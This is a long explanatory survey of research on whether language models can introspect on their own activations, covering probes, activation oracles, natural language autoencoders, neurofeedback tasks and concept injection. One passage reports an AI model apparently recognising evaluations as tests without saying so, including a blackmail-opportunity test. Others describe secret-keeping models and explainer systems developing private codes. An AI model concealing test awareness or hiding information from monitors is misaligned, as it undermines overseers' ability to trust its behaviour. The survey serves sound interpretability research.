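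Researchers also tend to find circuits by averaging over many examples of a task. The circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John in general may not be the one the model used to complete a particular sentence. Newer methods can be used to find a circuit for a single prompt, which suits activation introspection better, but the results are noisier without averaging.

Even the GPT-2 circuit has no settled list of heads. Gong and colleagues tested how closely different versions of it reproduced the full model's response to losing the three main heads. The mismatch was 0.47 for the circuit without backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding the eight heads from their search to the version without backups lowered its mismatch to 0.24. If someone asked GPT-2 how engaged "the name-copying circuit" was, the question could refer to at least three circuits.

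### When the measurements disagree

Suppose the logit lens gives an agreement of 0.43 on some prompt, the tuned lens gives 0.71, and the model reports that most of its layers agreed. The report is wrong by the first measurement and right by the second. There may be no fact about which lens is correct, because in ordinary use the model never decodes its intermediate layers. The logit lens shows what would come out if the final matrix were applied directly to a layer's state, and the tuned lens shows what a trained map can predict from that state. A report about agreement can only be wrong if the question defines "agreement" as one of these two measurements.

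A model could know exactly what a circuit contributed to its answer and still be unable to report the circuit's engagement as measured by ablation. The ablation result depends on how later components would have reacted to the missing signal, which can't be determined from the original run's activations without the weights. An experimenter can calculate the circuit's direct contribution, meaning what it wrote to the residual stream in the direction of the answer, without ablation. This is closer to a current state of the model, but it leaves out any help the circuit gave to later components. McGrath and colleagues found that direct contributions and ablation effects matched poorly in all but the late layers.

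Many reports can still be checked. Estimates for the three GPT-2 heads ranged from 11% to 46%, so a report of 90% would be wrong by every estimate, but a report of 30% could not be scored. The experimenter could also ask the model for comparisons, such as which of two prompts engaged the circuit more, and keep only the pairs on which the methods agree. Those pairs are probably the easy ones, though, and the wording of the prompts may give the answer away.

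Noise in the reference also limits how strongly any report can correlate with it. If two equally accurate reference methods with independent errors correlate at 0.49 across prompts, even a perfect report would correlate with either of them at only 0.7, the square root of 0.49. A correlation of 0.6 would then be close to the maximum, though it would seem mediocre to someone who assumed the reference was exact. If the two methods share a bias, their correlation will overstate their reliability.

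A search found no study that asks a model directly about its circuit engagement or layer-wise agreement, though one may exist. The closest work asks about other things. Naphade and colleagues used the logit lens on Qwen3-32B to follow its choice between two options through the layers. They also found that changing the attention pattern in layer 60 accounted for 23.9% of a shift in that choice, but they did not ask the model about either result. Atkinson and colleagues traced reports to particular layers, but those reports were about preferences. Li and colleagues (2025), whom Singh and colleagues cite, trained models to describe their own features and causal structure.

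*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) comes nearest. Ferrara altered parts of eight open-weight models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked each model whether its computation had changed. None answered better than chance. Ferrara also checked how much the altered part mattered for the answer, which is close to engagement as defined here, but used this check only to interpret the results. The study did not ask the models to report how much a circuit had contributed to an undisturbed answer.

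## How a self-report differs from a probe

The models in Ferrara's study could not correctly report whether their computation had changed, yet linear probes could recover information about the changes from the models' activations. These results are compatible because probes and self-reports test different things.

A probe learns from labelled examples of an internal state, but a model asked to report that state usually gets none. Its later layers have to detect the state, connect it with the question and put it into words. The model learned words such as "altered" from human writing, and almost none of that writing links them to particular patterns in its activations.

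| | Linear probe | Self-report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What reads the state | A separate classifier, at a place the experimenter picked | The model's own later computation |
| Where the labels come from | Examples that the experimenter labelled | Word meanings learned from text, unless the model had extra training |
| How it can go wrong | The classifier learns something that only accompanies the label | The model guesses from the text, misreads the question or prefers one answer |
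| What success proves | The information is present and can be decoded | Some relevant information reached the output |

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game, each with a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", that it was not to reveal. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly from a copy's activations, even while the copy was answering an unrelated request. This result is easy to overrate, because activations from the same copies appeared in both the probes' training and test data. A probe could therefore have learned to recognise the "leaf" copy without finding the concept of a leaf.

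Self-reports have a similar weakness, because an accurate report can be based on another internal state than the one it describes. For example, a model might correctly report that its layers disagreed about an answer by drawing on a state that represents how hard the question is, which tends to go with disagreement.

### Finding the altered sentence

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a probe and a model, the 64-layer OLMo 3 32B, the same task on the same trials. They showed the model nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and told it that some might be altered in its internal processing, though not in their words. They then asked it which sentence was altered.

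The researchers changed the activations at every word of one sentence by adding the same vector:

h ← h + α · r · v

The vector v has length 1 and r is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, so a strength of α = 4 adds a vector four times as long as a typical activation. The vector stood for a concept, such as volcanoes, in half of the lists and pointed in a random direction in the other half. The model's answer is whichever digit from 1 to 9 it scores highest. The probe predicts the digit from the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The researchers trained each probe on 288 labelled trials and tested it on lists left out of training. Guessing would be right one time in nine, or 11.1%.

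With the strength at 4 and the probe at layer 24, the scores were:

| Stage of training | Injection layer | Probe | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

After 8.4 billion tokens, the model may still be too early in training to follow the question, since the first stage alone runs to more than 4 trillion tokens. The large gap at that point may therefore have little to do with introspection. Asking the model which sentence mentions a dog would help check whether it can follow the question. The base model answered well by the end of its training, without any of the later training that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

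The released model did much worse when the injection came at layer 6 than at layer 0. A shortage of later layers can't explain this, since 57 remained above the injection, compared with 63 for layer 0. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a poor score at one injection site doesn't show a general inability to locate changes. A good score at one site also needs caution, because they chose layer 0 and strength 4, where the released model answered best, after looking at many settings. An injection that strong, straight after the first layer, may also come close to changing the words themselves, in which case the model could just be picking the sentence that reads oddly.

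The probe could locate the injection even in an untrained network, where it scored 37.2%, against 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In a further experiment, the researchers gave three networks random weights, left out the instructions and the question, and added a random vector at layer 6. At strength 8, probes applied just after the list found the right sentence 31.5% of the time, and probes applied 256 tokens later found it 21.5% of the time. Without an injection, they scored 11.5% and 10.9%. When the researchers stopped later positions from attending to the altered words, the trace of the injection disappeared from those positions.

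A random network does not use this information, but a trained classifier can still detect it because attention mixes earlier positions into later ones whatever the weights are. The probes were also brittle. They still scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new numbered lists, but fell to about chance when the researchers removed the numbering from the same text, which also made it shorter.

Rubin and colleagues conclude only that a simple probe can find the location so easily that a model may report it correctly without broader access to its own computation, such as its reasoning. This doesn't rule out introspection, and the comparison doesn't show that the model's answer depends on the same features as the probe's. An experimenter could test that dependence by removing the direction the probe uses and checking whether the model still names the right sentence.

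### Handing activations to a language model

A linear probe predicts one property, as a number or a class. To get more open-ended descriptions, researchers have given activations to a language model and asked what they mean. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods from 2024, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) and SelfIE (Haozhe Chen and colleagues). Both take the activation at the last token of some text, insert it into a separate prompt and have a model continue from there. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) did this with features from sparse autoencoders, asking a model "What does X mean?" and replacing the activation at X with the feature's direction.

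The verbaliser is the model that writes the description, and the target is the model that the activation came from. If they are the same model, neither method requires training. The results are erratic, though, and some plausible explanations are made up.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train the verbaliser for the job, starting from a copy of the target. The prompt for an Activation Oracle contains a layer number, one or more placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds a vector v from the target to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

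h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions the target was following, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about the words just before or after the activation's position. As with an ordinary probe, the labels come from texts the researchers already know, but they cover many questions at once. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the project, describes oracles as potential probes "on demand", because the user only has to write a question.

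Oracles can find information that the text doesn't contain. In one test, the targets were fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B that hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the targets had learned randomly assigned facts about 100 invented people, and the prompt gave only a name. Oracles for the open models got about 14% of the facts right, while untrained copies of those models got about 5%. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%.

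These scores leave plenty of room for error, and some errors are hard to spot. Anthropic gives the example of a target whose activations represent several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion. An oracle given those activations might infer the conclusion and wrongly report that the target represents it. A linear probe is less prone to this error because it only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation.

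Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and an earlier kind of trained verbaliser for this problem. On factual questions, such as what currency a country uses, a trained verbaliser based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% when it read activations. The ordinary model also averaged 64% when it read only the original text, so the test couldn't show that the activations had revealed anything beyond the text.

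Li and colleagues then trained a target on made-up facts about fictional people. The verbalisers, which had not been trained on these facts, scored zero on all six attributes. Next, they trained a verbaliser on the facts and gave it activations from a target that had not been trained on them. This verbaliser gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful description of the target's knowledge should have scored zero. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses probably explain some of the right answers. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that broader training helps a verbaliser extract information that only the target has, but most of its answers about the fictional people were still wrong.

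An oracle can also contain a piece of information and fail to report it. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on activations from their secret-keeping copies of Qwen3-8B. For copies that would give hints and had been trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same word only 35%. A probe could still find the word inside these oracles. Perhaps they learned to ignore it because it was present throughout their training and never helped them choose between answers.

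*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) asked four oracles to rate their confidence numerically and found that none of the oracles' ratings usefully indicated whether an answer was correct. For free-text answers, the best indicator was how often twenty sampled answers agreed.

### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what happens inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead trains models to turn an activation into text and back. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a single activation h and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.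 The reconstructor receives only this text and has to produce a vector ĥ that matches h.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer ĥ comes to h. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

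This training uses no labels, but it follows an earlier step that does use them. Without that step the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking" about at the point where a text breaks off. This step alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. It also means that the explanations began as imitations of Opus's guesses about another model, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

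Some explanations describe states that affect the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, with matching changes to "carrots" and "habit". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations at the line break. When the added vector was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time. This is better evidence than a probe score because it shows that the described state influences what the model writes.

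Many details in the explanations are false, however. One explanation correctly identified a text's subject as Korean historical records but falsely claimed that the text mentioned a particular source. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Claims about the text can be checked against it, but a false claim about what the model was considering would be much harder to catch.

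A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation, because the text only has to contain enough for the reconstructor to work with. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), verbalisers and reconstructors trained together on a synthetic task regularly developed private codes, in which the reconstruction relied on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own systems. When they paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training. By contrast, Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that when the same basic recipe was used on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour but also included more and more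 unsupported details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare asking the model with using their verbaliser, which explains a single activation in words. They looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test as a test, and counted a transcript if the verbaliser's explanation at any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned this. On seven of sixteen evaluations, they counted more than 5% of the transcripts although the model's own text never raised the possibility. They could have asked the model directly afterwards, but it might have answered dishonestly, or used the whole transcript to reach a suspicion that it didn't have while it was working. The verbaliser receives only one activation, so it has less to reason from, though it can still infer too much. It can also miss awareness that the model expresses. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model's own text showed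 awareness more often than the explanations did.

### A copy that describes the original

A model has arguably introspected if a copy of it correctly describes one of its activations. The case is strongest when the copy has had no extra training. Graziano and de Lucena (2026) freeze the language model and train only an adapter, which converts an activation into an input that the model can process as if it were a word. The adapter can have as few as d + 1 adjustable numbers, where d is the length of the activation vector. An adapter that small can store little about what thousands of different vectors mean, so most of that knowledge must come from the model. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* describes this by saying that "the model interprets itself". Models also seem to have an advantage with their own activations, since *Training Language Models to Explain Their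 Own Computations* (2025) found that a model generally explained itself better than a different model could.

When software copies a model's internal state to the place where the model writes about it, the result somewhat resembles an ordinary self-report, in which attention carries the state there. Someone who cares only about whether the model's weights can interpret its states might see no important difference between the two.

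Singh and colleagues reject this interpretation. They attribute the copy's advantage to architecture and don't consider it evidence of introspection. A copy works in the same representational space as the original, while other models first have to learn how the two spaces correspond. Results from Li and colleagues fit this account. A Ministral model they trained to read Llama's activations answered none of the currency questions correctly, while Llama's own verbaliser answered 79% correctly. But *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single decoder that learned to explain activations from several different models, so shared weights make the job easier but aren't necessary.

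An oracle also reads its own model's activations in the same way as another model's, so it doesn't need to recognize a state as its own. Karvonen and colleagues applied theirs to fine-tuned variants of the target and even to the difference between two models' activations. The experimenter chooses which layer and position to read, takes the vector out of one run and puts it into another. This fails Lindsey's internality criterion, which requires the state's influence on the report to stay inside the model, and it seems to conflict with Naphade and colleagues' description, which rules out external probes. Under the definition of activation introspection, a copy that reads the original's activations is therefore a probe, though an unusually versatile one.

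Extraction can also give an oracle more blocks in which to interpret a state. In the 32-block example, a state that forms in block 28 is available to only four blocks at later positions in the same run. An oracle would receive that state after its second block and have 30 blocks left to interpret it, so it could describe states that arise too late for the model to report. If a frozen copy can describe a state that the model can't report when asked, the model's weights can evidently put the state into words. The model may instead fail because the state never reaches the right layers or because it doesn't connect the state with the question.

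A copy's success is harder to interpret because the copy also shares the original's knowledge and habits, so it might correctly guess what the original was thinking from only a rough idea of the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges this about its own verbaliser, which starts from the same base model as the target, but does not establish whether the verbaliser is reading the activations or guessing. An experimenter could distinguish the two by giving the target a fact or a state that the copy has no reason to expect, as Li and colleagues did with their fictional people.

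## Reports about states that arise in ordinary processing

An experimenter can put labelled examples, like those used to train a probe, in a model's prompt and let the model work out what the labels stand for. The labels come from the activations that ordinary sentences produce, so the experimenter doesn't have to plant anything in the model. This method also lets the experimenter ask about states that have no name, such as a high value along the eighth-largest direction of variation in layer 16.

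In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind by adapting neurofeedback, in which people watch a score computed from their own brain activity and try to change it.

### Labelling sentences by their activations

The sentences came from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The researchers used 600 sentences to find directions in activation space and another 600 for the test. For each test sentence, they averaged the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens to get a vector h̄, and projected it onto a chosen direction w:

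a = w · h̄

label = 1 if a ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold θ is the median, so about half of the sentences get each label.

The prompt is a long dialogue in which the user keeps writing "Say something" and each reply is a sentence from the dataset followed by its label. In the instructions, the researchers describe the label as the "score of the activation of your brain" and ask the model to work out how it is calculated. All the labels in a dialogue use the same layer and direction, but the researchers don't tell the model which. The dialogue ends with a new sentence, and the researchers check whether the model gives a higher logit to "0" or to "1".

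The study used two kinds of direction. The first came from training a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict from a layer's activations whether a sentence describes acceptable behaviour. This direction roughly represents morality. The second kind came from principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. Most of these components overlap little with the morality direction and have no obvious meaning.

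Llama 3.1 8B labelled new sentences more accurately as the number of examples grew. It learned the morality direction fastest and reached its highest accuracy there. Among the principal components, it did better on those that explained more variance. Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that a direction is easier to report if it has a clear meaning or explains much of the variance, though these two factors didn't explain why accuracy differed between layers. A linear classifier that read the activations directly did much better than Llama.

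From this they infer that the directions a model can report form a "metacognitively reportable space" with far fewer dimensions than the whole activation space. They don't estimate its size. For a related task, in which the model tries to change its activations, they estimate that it can control between 32 and 128 dimensions. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions.

### What the sentences give away

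Suppose the labels follow the morality direction, so that "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" gets one label and the same sentence with "hated" gets the other. After a few such pairs, a person who knew nothing about the model's activations could label the next sentence. Li, Xiong and colleagues don't claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. They value the method because it specifies exactly which internal state the model has to report.

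Singh and colleagues tested how much of the result depends on the text. In one control, they shuffled the morality labels before training the logistic regression. The regression still produces a direction, and every sentence has a value along it, so there is still a correct answer about the model's activations. But the direction no longer corresponds to anything a reader would notice in the sentences. Accuracy fell to near the score the model would get by always choosing the more common label. The same happened in Llama 3.1 70B and in a Qwen 2.5 model whose longer context left room for more examples.

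The model's failure on the shuffled-label control doesn't show that it has no access to its morality direction. If models can report only a small set of directions, as Li, Xiong and colleagues propose, a direction fitted to shuffled labels would probably lie mostly outside that set, and the model should fail on it. But in this experiment the model succeeds only when the text contains clues, so its success on morality can't be evidence of access.

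For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on layer-0 representations, the token vectors that the model looks up before any block runs. They averaged these vectors over each sentence, so the classifiers received little more than a list of the sentence's words. Given as many examples as the model, the classifiers predicted the labels at least as well. Singh and colleagues report this result for the first component and similar results for the others.

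The text could also explain why meaning and variance mattered. A direction with a clear meaning is easy to learn from labelled sentences because the meaning is in the sentences. A direction with high variance may follow a broad property of the text, such as topic or length. The "reportable space" might then be only the directions that a good reader could learn to label from a few hundred examples. An experimenter could test this by having a different model label Llama's activations from the same examples.

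Later work on controlling activations supports the same conclusion. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) found that when models could write freely, another model of similar competence could move a model's activation scores as far as the model itself could, so success didn't require access to one's own activations. When the text was fixed, the paper found small effects in three of ten models, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) found small, inconsistent effects in 45 of 120 settings.

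### Two answers competing inside a model

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, chose a label that is less obvious from the text and closer to layer-wise agreement. Their prompts set up a conflict, for instance by citing an encyclopedia for the claim that New York is the capital of France and then asking what the capital is. The model reasons in writing before giving a final answer, and may represent both New York and Paris along the way. The researchers call these representations beliefs, but they don't mean that the model takes either answer to be true.

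To measure how strongly the model represents an answer, they use Patchscopes, the method that inserts an activation into a separate prompt. Here the prompt is "Sure, I'll tell you about x", with the activation in place of x. Let hᵢₗ be the state at token i and layer l. The score ψ(hᵢₗ, b) is 1 if the model's continuation names answer b in any of several attempts, and 0 if it never does. Belief Dominance is the average of these scores over the whole reasoning passage g, which has |g| tokens, and L layers:

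BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) · Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b)

Suppose the passage has 50 tokens and the researchers examine 20 layers, giving 1,000 states. If 600 of them yield "Paris" and 150 yield "New York", Paris scores 0.60 and New York 0.15, a difference of 0.45. In practice, the researchers compared answers using about a quarter of the layers (54 to 73 in the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B) and left out tokens where neither answer appeared.

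The measure reflects more than whether a name is mentioned. In Gemma 3 27B, the median difference was 0.45 in favour of the true answer when the prompt was a plain question. It was 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer without asserting it, as in "New York is a city", and −0.35 when the prompt asserted the wrong answer. The difference predicted the model's final answer in 90% of cases, compared with 73.6% for the logit lens on the same layers and 72.8% for counting how often each answer occurred in the written reasoning.

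Belief Dominance also contains information that the final output lacks. In 64% of the cases where a model resisted the false claim, it had still represented the false answer strongly while reasoning, but the final logits did not show this. That fits Naphade and colleagues' description of a processing state distinct from the output.

Belief Dominance differs from layer-wise agreement. Agreement compares each layer's prediction with the final one at a single position, whereas Belief Dominance tracks a named answer through a whole passage and ignores the final prediction. The score is 0.5 whether "Paris" appears in every layer at half of the tokens or in half of the layers at every token, even though the layers agree only in the first case. A model could therefore report Belief Dominance perfectly without being able to report whether its layers agreed. Even so, no closer test seems to exist.

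### Rating an answer as low, middle or high

For the self-report test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the scores into three groups labelled 1 (low), 2 (middle) and 3 (high). They did this separately for the true and the false answer, so the task did not require the model to compare their strengths. Each prompt contained 30 questions with their labels, ten from each group, followed by a new question. As in the earlier test, the instructions described the label only as a score of brain activation.

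Gemma chose the right label 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% for the false one. Llama scored 46% and 54%. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On a second task, about what a pronoun referred to, Gemma scored 39% to 43% and Llama stayed close to chance. Errors were about twice as common for scores near a boundary between groups as for scores far from a boundary (63% versus 32%), so part of the difficulty comes from dividing a continuous score into three groups.

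A more basic problem is that the model isn't in the state it has to rate. The labels come from an earlier run in which the model reasoned, typically for 70 to 100 tokens. In the rating task, it outputs a digit without reasoning first, so it has to predict how strongly it would represent New York if it reasoned about the question. Even if every rating were correct, this would be closer to the self-prediction that Binder and colleagues studied than to a report on current activations.

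Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested in two ways whether the models were inferring their answers from the text. First, they took the examples only from prompt types that weren't in the test, such as claims attributed to Reddit. Accuracy barely changed (45% compared with 47%), so the model wasn't just matching prompt types to labels. Second, they had Gemma and Llama predict each other's labels in 356 cases where the two models' scores diverged. Each model predicted its own labels better than the other's.

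### Predicting the labels from two names

Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the layer-0 vectors of just two names, such as "France" and "New York". The classifiers received no question and no sign that the prompt contained a false claim. Singh and colleagues also repeated the comparison on a test set with equal numbers of low, middle and high labels, since the original set was uneven:

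| Model and answer rated | Model, original test set | Two-name classifier, original test set | Model, balanced test set | Two-name classifier, balanced test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

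The classifiers matched or beat the models in every case. Llama's best result, 0.54, depended heavily on the uneven test set and dropped to 0.39 on the balanced one. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up something simple, such as how common a name is. Models recall facts about common names more reliably, and a name's frequency also affects how readily they accept a claim that contradicts what they learned in training.

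The classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, so the comparison doesn't show that an outsider with the text and only 30 examples would have done as well. But a large language model has already learned which cities are famous, so it may not need 450 examples. To the extent that the models could predict the labels, the labels mostly follow from the names, which is enough to undermine the original accuracy as evidence of access.

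The comparison between Gemma and Llama is harder to explain this way, since both models had the same text. Perhaps each model is better than the other at judging which names are familiar to itself. That would be a kind of special knowledge, but it wouldn't require the model to monitor a competition between two answers. Some of the advantage may also come from the choice of cases. In all 356, Gemma's score was extreme and Llama's was moderate, so a general habit of giving extreme or moderate ratings could have contributed.

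### Changing the state without changing the text

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also ran a causal check, which a classifier trained on names can't dismiss so easily. They took a hidden state h′ from which Patchscopes decodes the false answer, and added it to the model's own state h while the model read the question it had to rate:

h ← (h + α · h′) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + α · h′‖

With α = 2, the added state has twice the weight of the original, and the last factor restores the original length. They applied this at layer 20 to the tokens of the question that followed the false answer. The text of the question and the 30 examples stayed the same.

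The ratings moved in the expected direction. In Gemma, "high" ratings for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%, and "low" ratings for the true answer rose from 48% to 58%. In Llama, "high" ratings for the false answer rose from 7% to 24%, and "low" ratings for the true answer rose from 23% to 73%. On average, ratings shifted by 0.52 on the three-point scale. Adding a state that encoded an unrelated name shifted them by only 0.09, so the effect isn't a general reaction to disturbance.

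Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be computing its rating from the two names, in which case the added state only changes the input to that computation. The check would then show that the model uses its representation of New York, which nobody doubts, but not that it has introspective access to that representation.

This objection applies to only part of the result. The ratings changed while the words stayed the same, so they can't depend on the words alone. They are at least partly grounded in Lindsey's sense, because a different internal state led to a different rating. Li, Xiong and colleagues did not show this with their labelling task, which didn't intervene on the model's internal state.

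The results don't establish that the ratings are about Belief Dominance. Adding an internal state for New York just after the words "New York" probably has much the same effect as mentioning the city again. A model that rated New York by how prominent it was in the question would raise its rating, just as a model that monitored its own beliefs would. The control with an unrelated name can't separate the two explanations, since an unrelated name shouldn't make New York more prominent either. The lower ratings for the true answer add little evidence, because the two scores tend to move in opposite directions and the model could have learned this pattern from the examples.

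Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues concede most of this. They chose the added state because their measure decodes the false answer from it, so the intervention and the labels both depend on that measure. They also accept that the model may have produced its rating by "ordinary downstream computation" on the added content, without a separate process monitoring that content. Singh and colleagues require such a second-order process for introspection.

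The check also measured only whether the ratings moved, not whether they became correct. To test that, an experimenter could make the same change, let the model reason, measure the new Belief Dominance and compare it with the rating in each case. The experimenter could also compare the added state with a prompt that mentions New York more often, much as Singh and colleagues did for planted concepts. If both raised the ratings equally despite having different effects on Belief Dominance, the model would be rating prominence rather than Belief Dominance.

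### Using a conflict without reporting it

A model might detect a conflict between two answers and act on it without being able to put it into words. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues looked for this by computing a conflict score, which is high when a model represents both answers strongly and about equally. When they told Llama to trust the user, it adopted the user's false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict cases. When they told it to trust its own knowledge, it did so in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict cases. Llama therefore followed both instructions more often when the conflict was greater.

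They then increased the conflict directly by adding states that encoded both answers, in cases where Llama had originally given the true answer. This flipped the answer in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the false answer, but in only 1.4% when it favoured the true one. They argue that steering alone can't explain the gap, because the intervention was the same in both conditions.

But Llama may already have favoured the true answer less when it was told to trust the user. Across all prompts, the median difference in favour of the true answer was 0.12 with those instructions and 0.26 with instructions to trust itself. If the cases in this experiment followed that pattern, the same push would flip more answers when Llama was told to trust the user because those answers were closer to flipping, even if the model didn't detect the conflict.

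### Ratings that follow a different state

*Don't Ask* (2026) also reports that a state can influence a model's numeric self-rating without making the rating accurate. Models rated their own states during conversations, and the study compared these ratings with probes for the same states. A rating often matched the probe for a different concept better than the probe for the concept in the question, even though steering a model along an emotional direction changed its rating as expected. Weak probes don't seem to explain the mismatch, since the probes captured distinct information about the conversations.

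The same comparison would be useful for Belief Dominance. If a model's ratings for New York matched a plain measure of the name's familiarity better than they matched the Belief Dominance score, the model would be answering a different question from the one the experimenter intended. *Don't Ask* also found that asking a model for a rating disturbs the states being rated. A model could therefore describe its state correctly at the time of answering but be wrong about its state before the question.

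## Reports about states planted by an experimenter

A text usually contains clues to the states it produces in a model. In concept injection, the experimenter adds a vector that represents a concept to the model's activations and leaves the text unchanged, so the text contains no clues to the injected concept. Researchers disagree about whether a model that reports the injection has recognised anything.

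### How concept injection works

In October 2025, Lindsey published the design that most later studies follow. Suppose the concept is volcanoes. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about volcanoes" and records its activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. The experimenter repeats this with many other words and subtracts the average:

v = a(volcanoes) − average of a(other words)

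The subtraction removes whatever all these prompts have in common. In a new conversation that has nothing to do with volcanoes, the experimenter adds the vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

h ← h + α · v

The strength α has to suit the model, because a weak vector has no visible effect and a very strong one makes the model write nonsense. Strengths from different studies aren't comparable, since some researchers first rescale v to a length of 1.

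The experimenter opens the new conversation by telling the model that "thoughts" can be injected into its activations and that this will happen in half of the trials. The experimenter then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. In Lindsey's version, the injection starts just before this question and continues while the model writes its reply. Sham trials use the same text without injecting a vector.

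Later studies also ask where the injection is, so there are three tasks, and a model could pass each of them without recognising a planted state:

| Task | Typical question | How a model could pass anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | "Do you detect an injected thought?" | The vector raises the chance of "yes" to any question |
| Naming | "What is the thought about?" | The vector makes the concept's name more likely in any text |
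| Locating | "Which sentence has the injected thought?" | The model picks the altered sentence whatever the question is |

### Claude's reports of injected thoughts

Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 randomly chosen words. A separate model counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, affirmed an injected thought and then named the right concept. Without the requirement that the affirmation come first, a model could pass if it wrote "volcanoes" under the vector's influence, detected that the word was out of place and inferred an injection from its own text.

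Claude Opus 4.1, the newest of the nine, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials, which suggests that its true rate of false alarms is below about 3%. The difference between the two rates is too large to be luck. But Lindsey found the best setting by trying many, so a fresh test at that setting might give a somewhat lower success rate.

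Success depended heavily on the injection layer and peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model. With injections at later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection, or reported one only after mentioning the concept. In one reply it denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

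Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. With weaker injections, the model usually denied detecting a thought, though the denial sometimes showed the vector's influence: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated the response, and a model injected with "dust" described a speck of dust as if it could see one.

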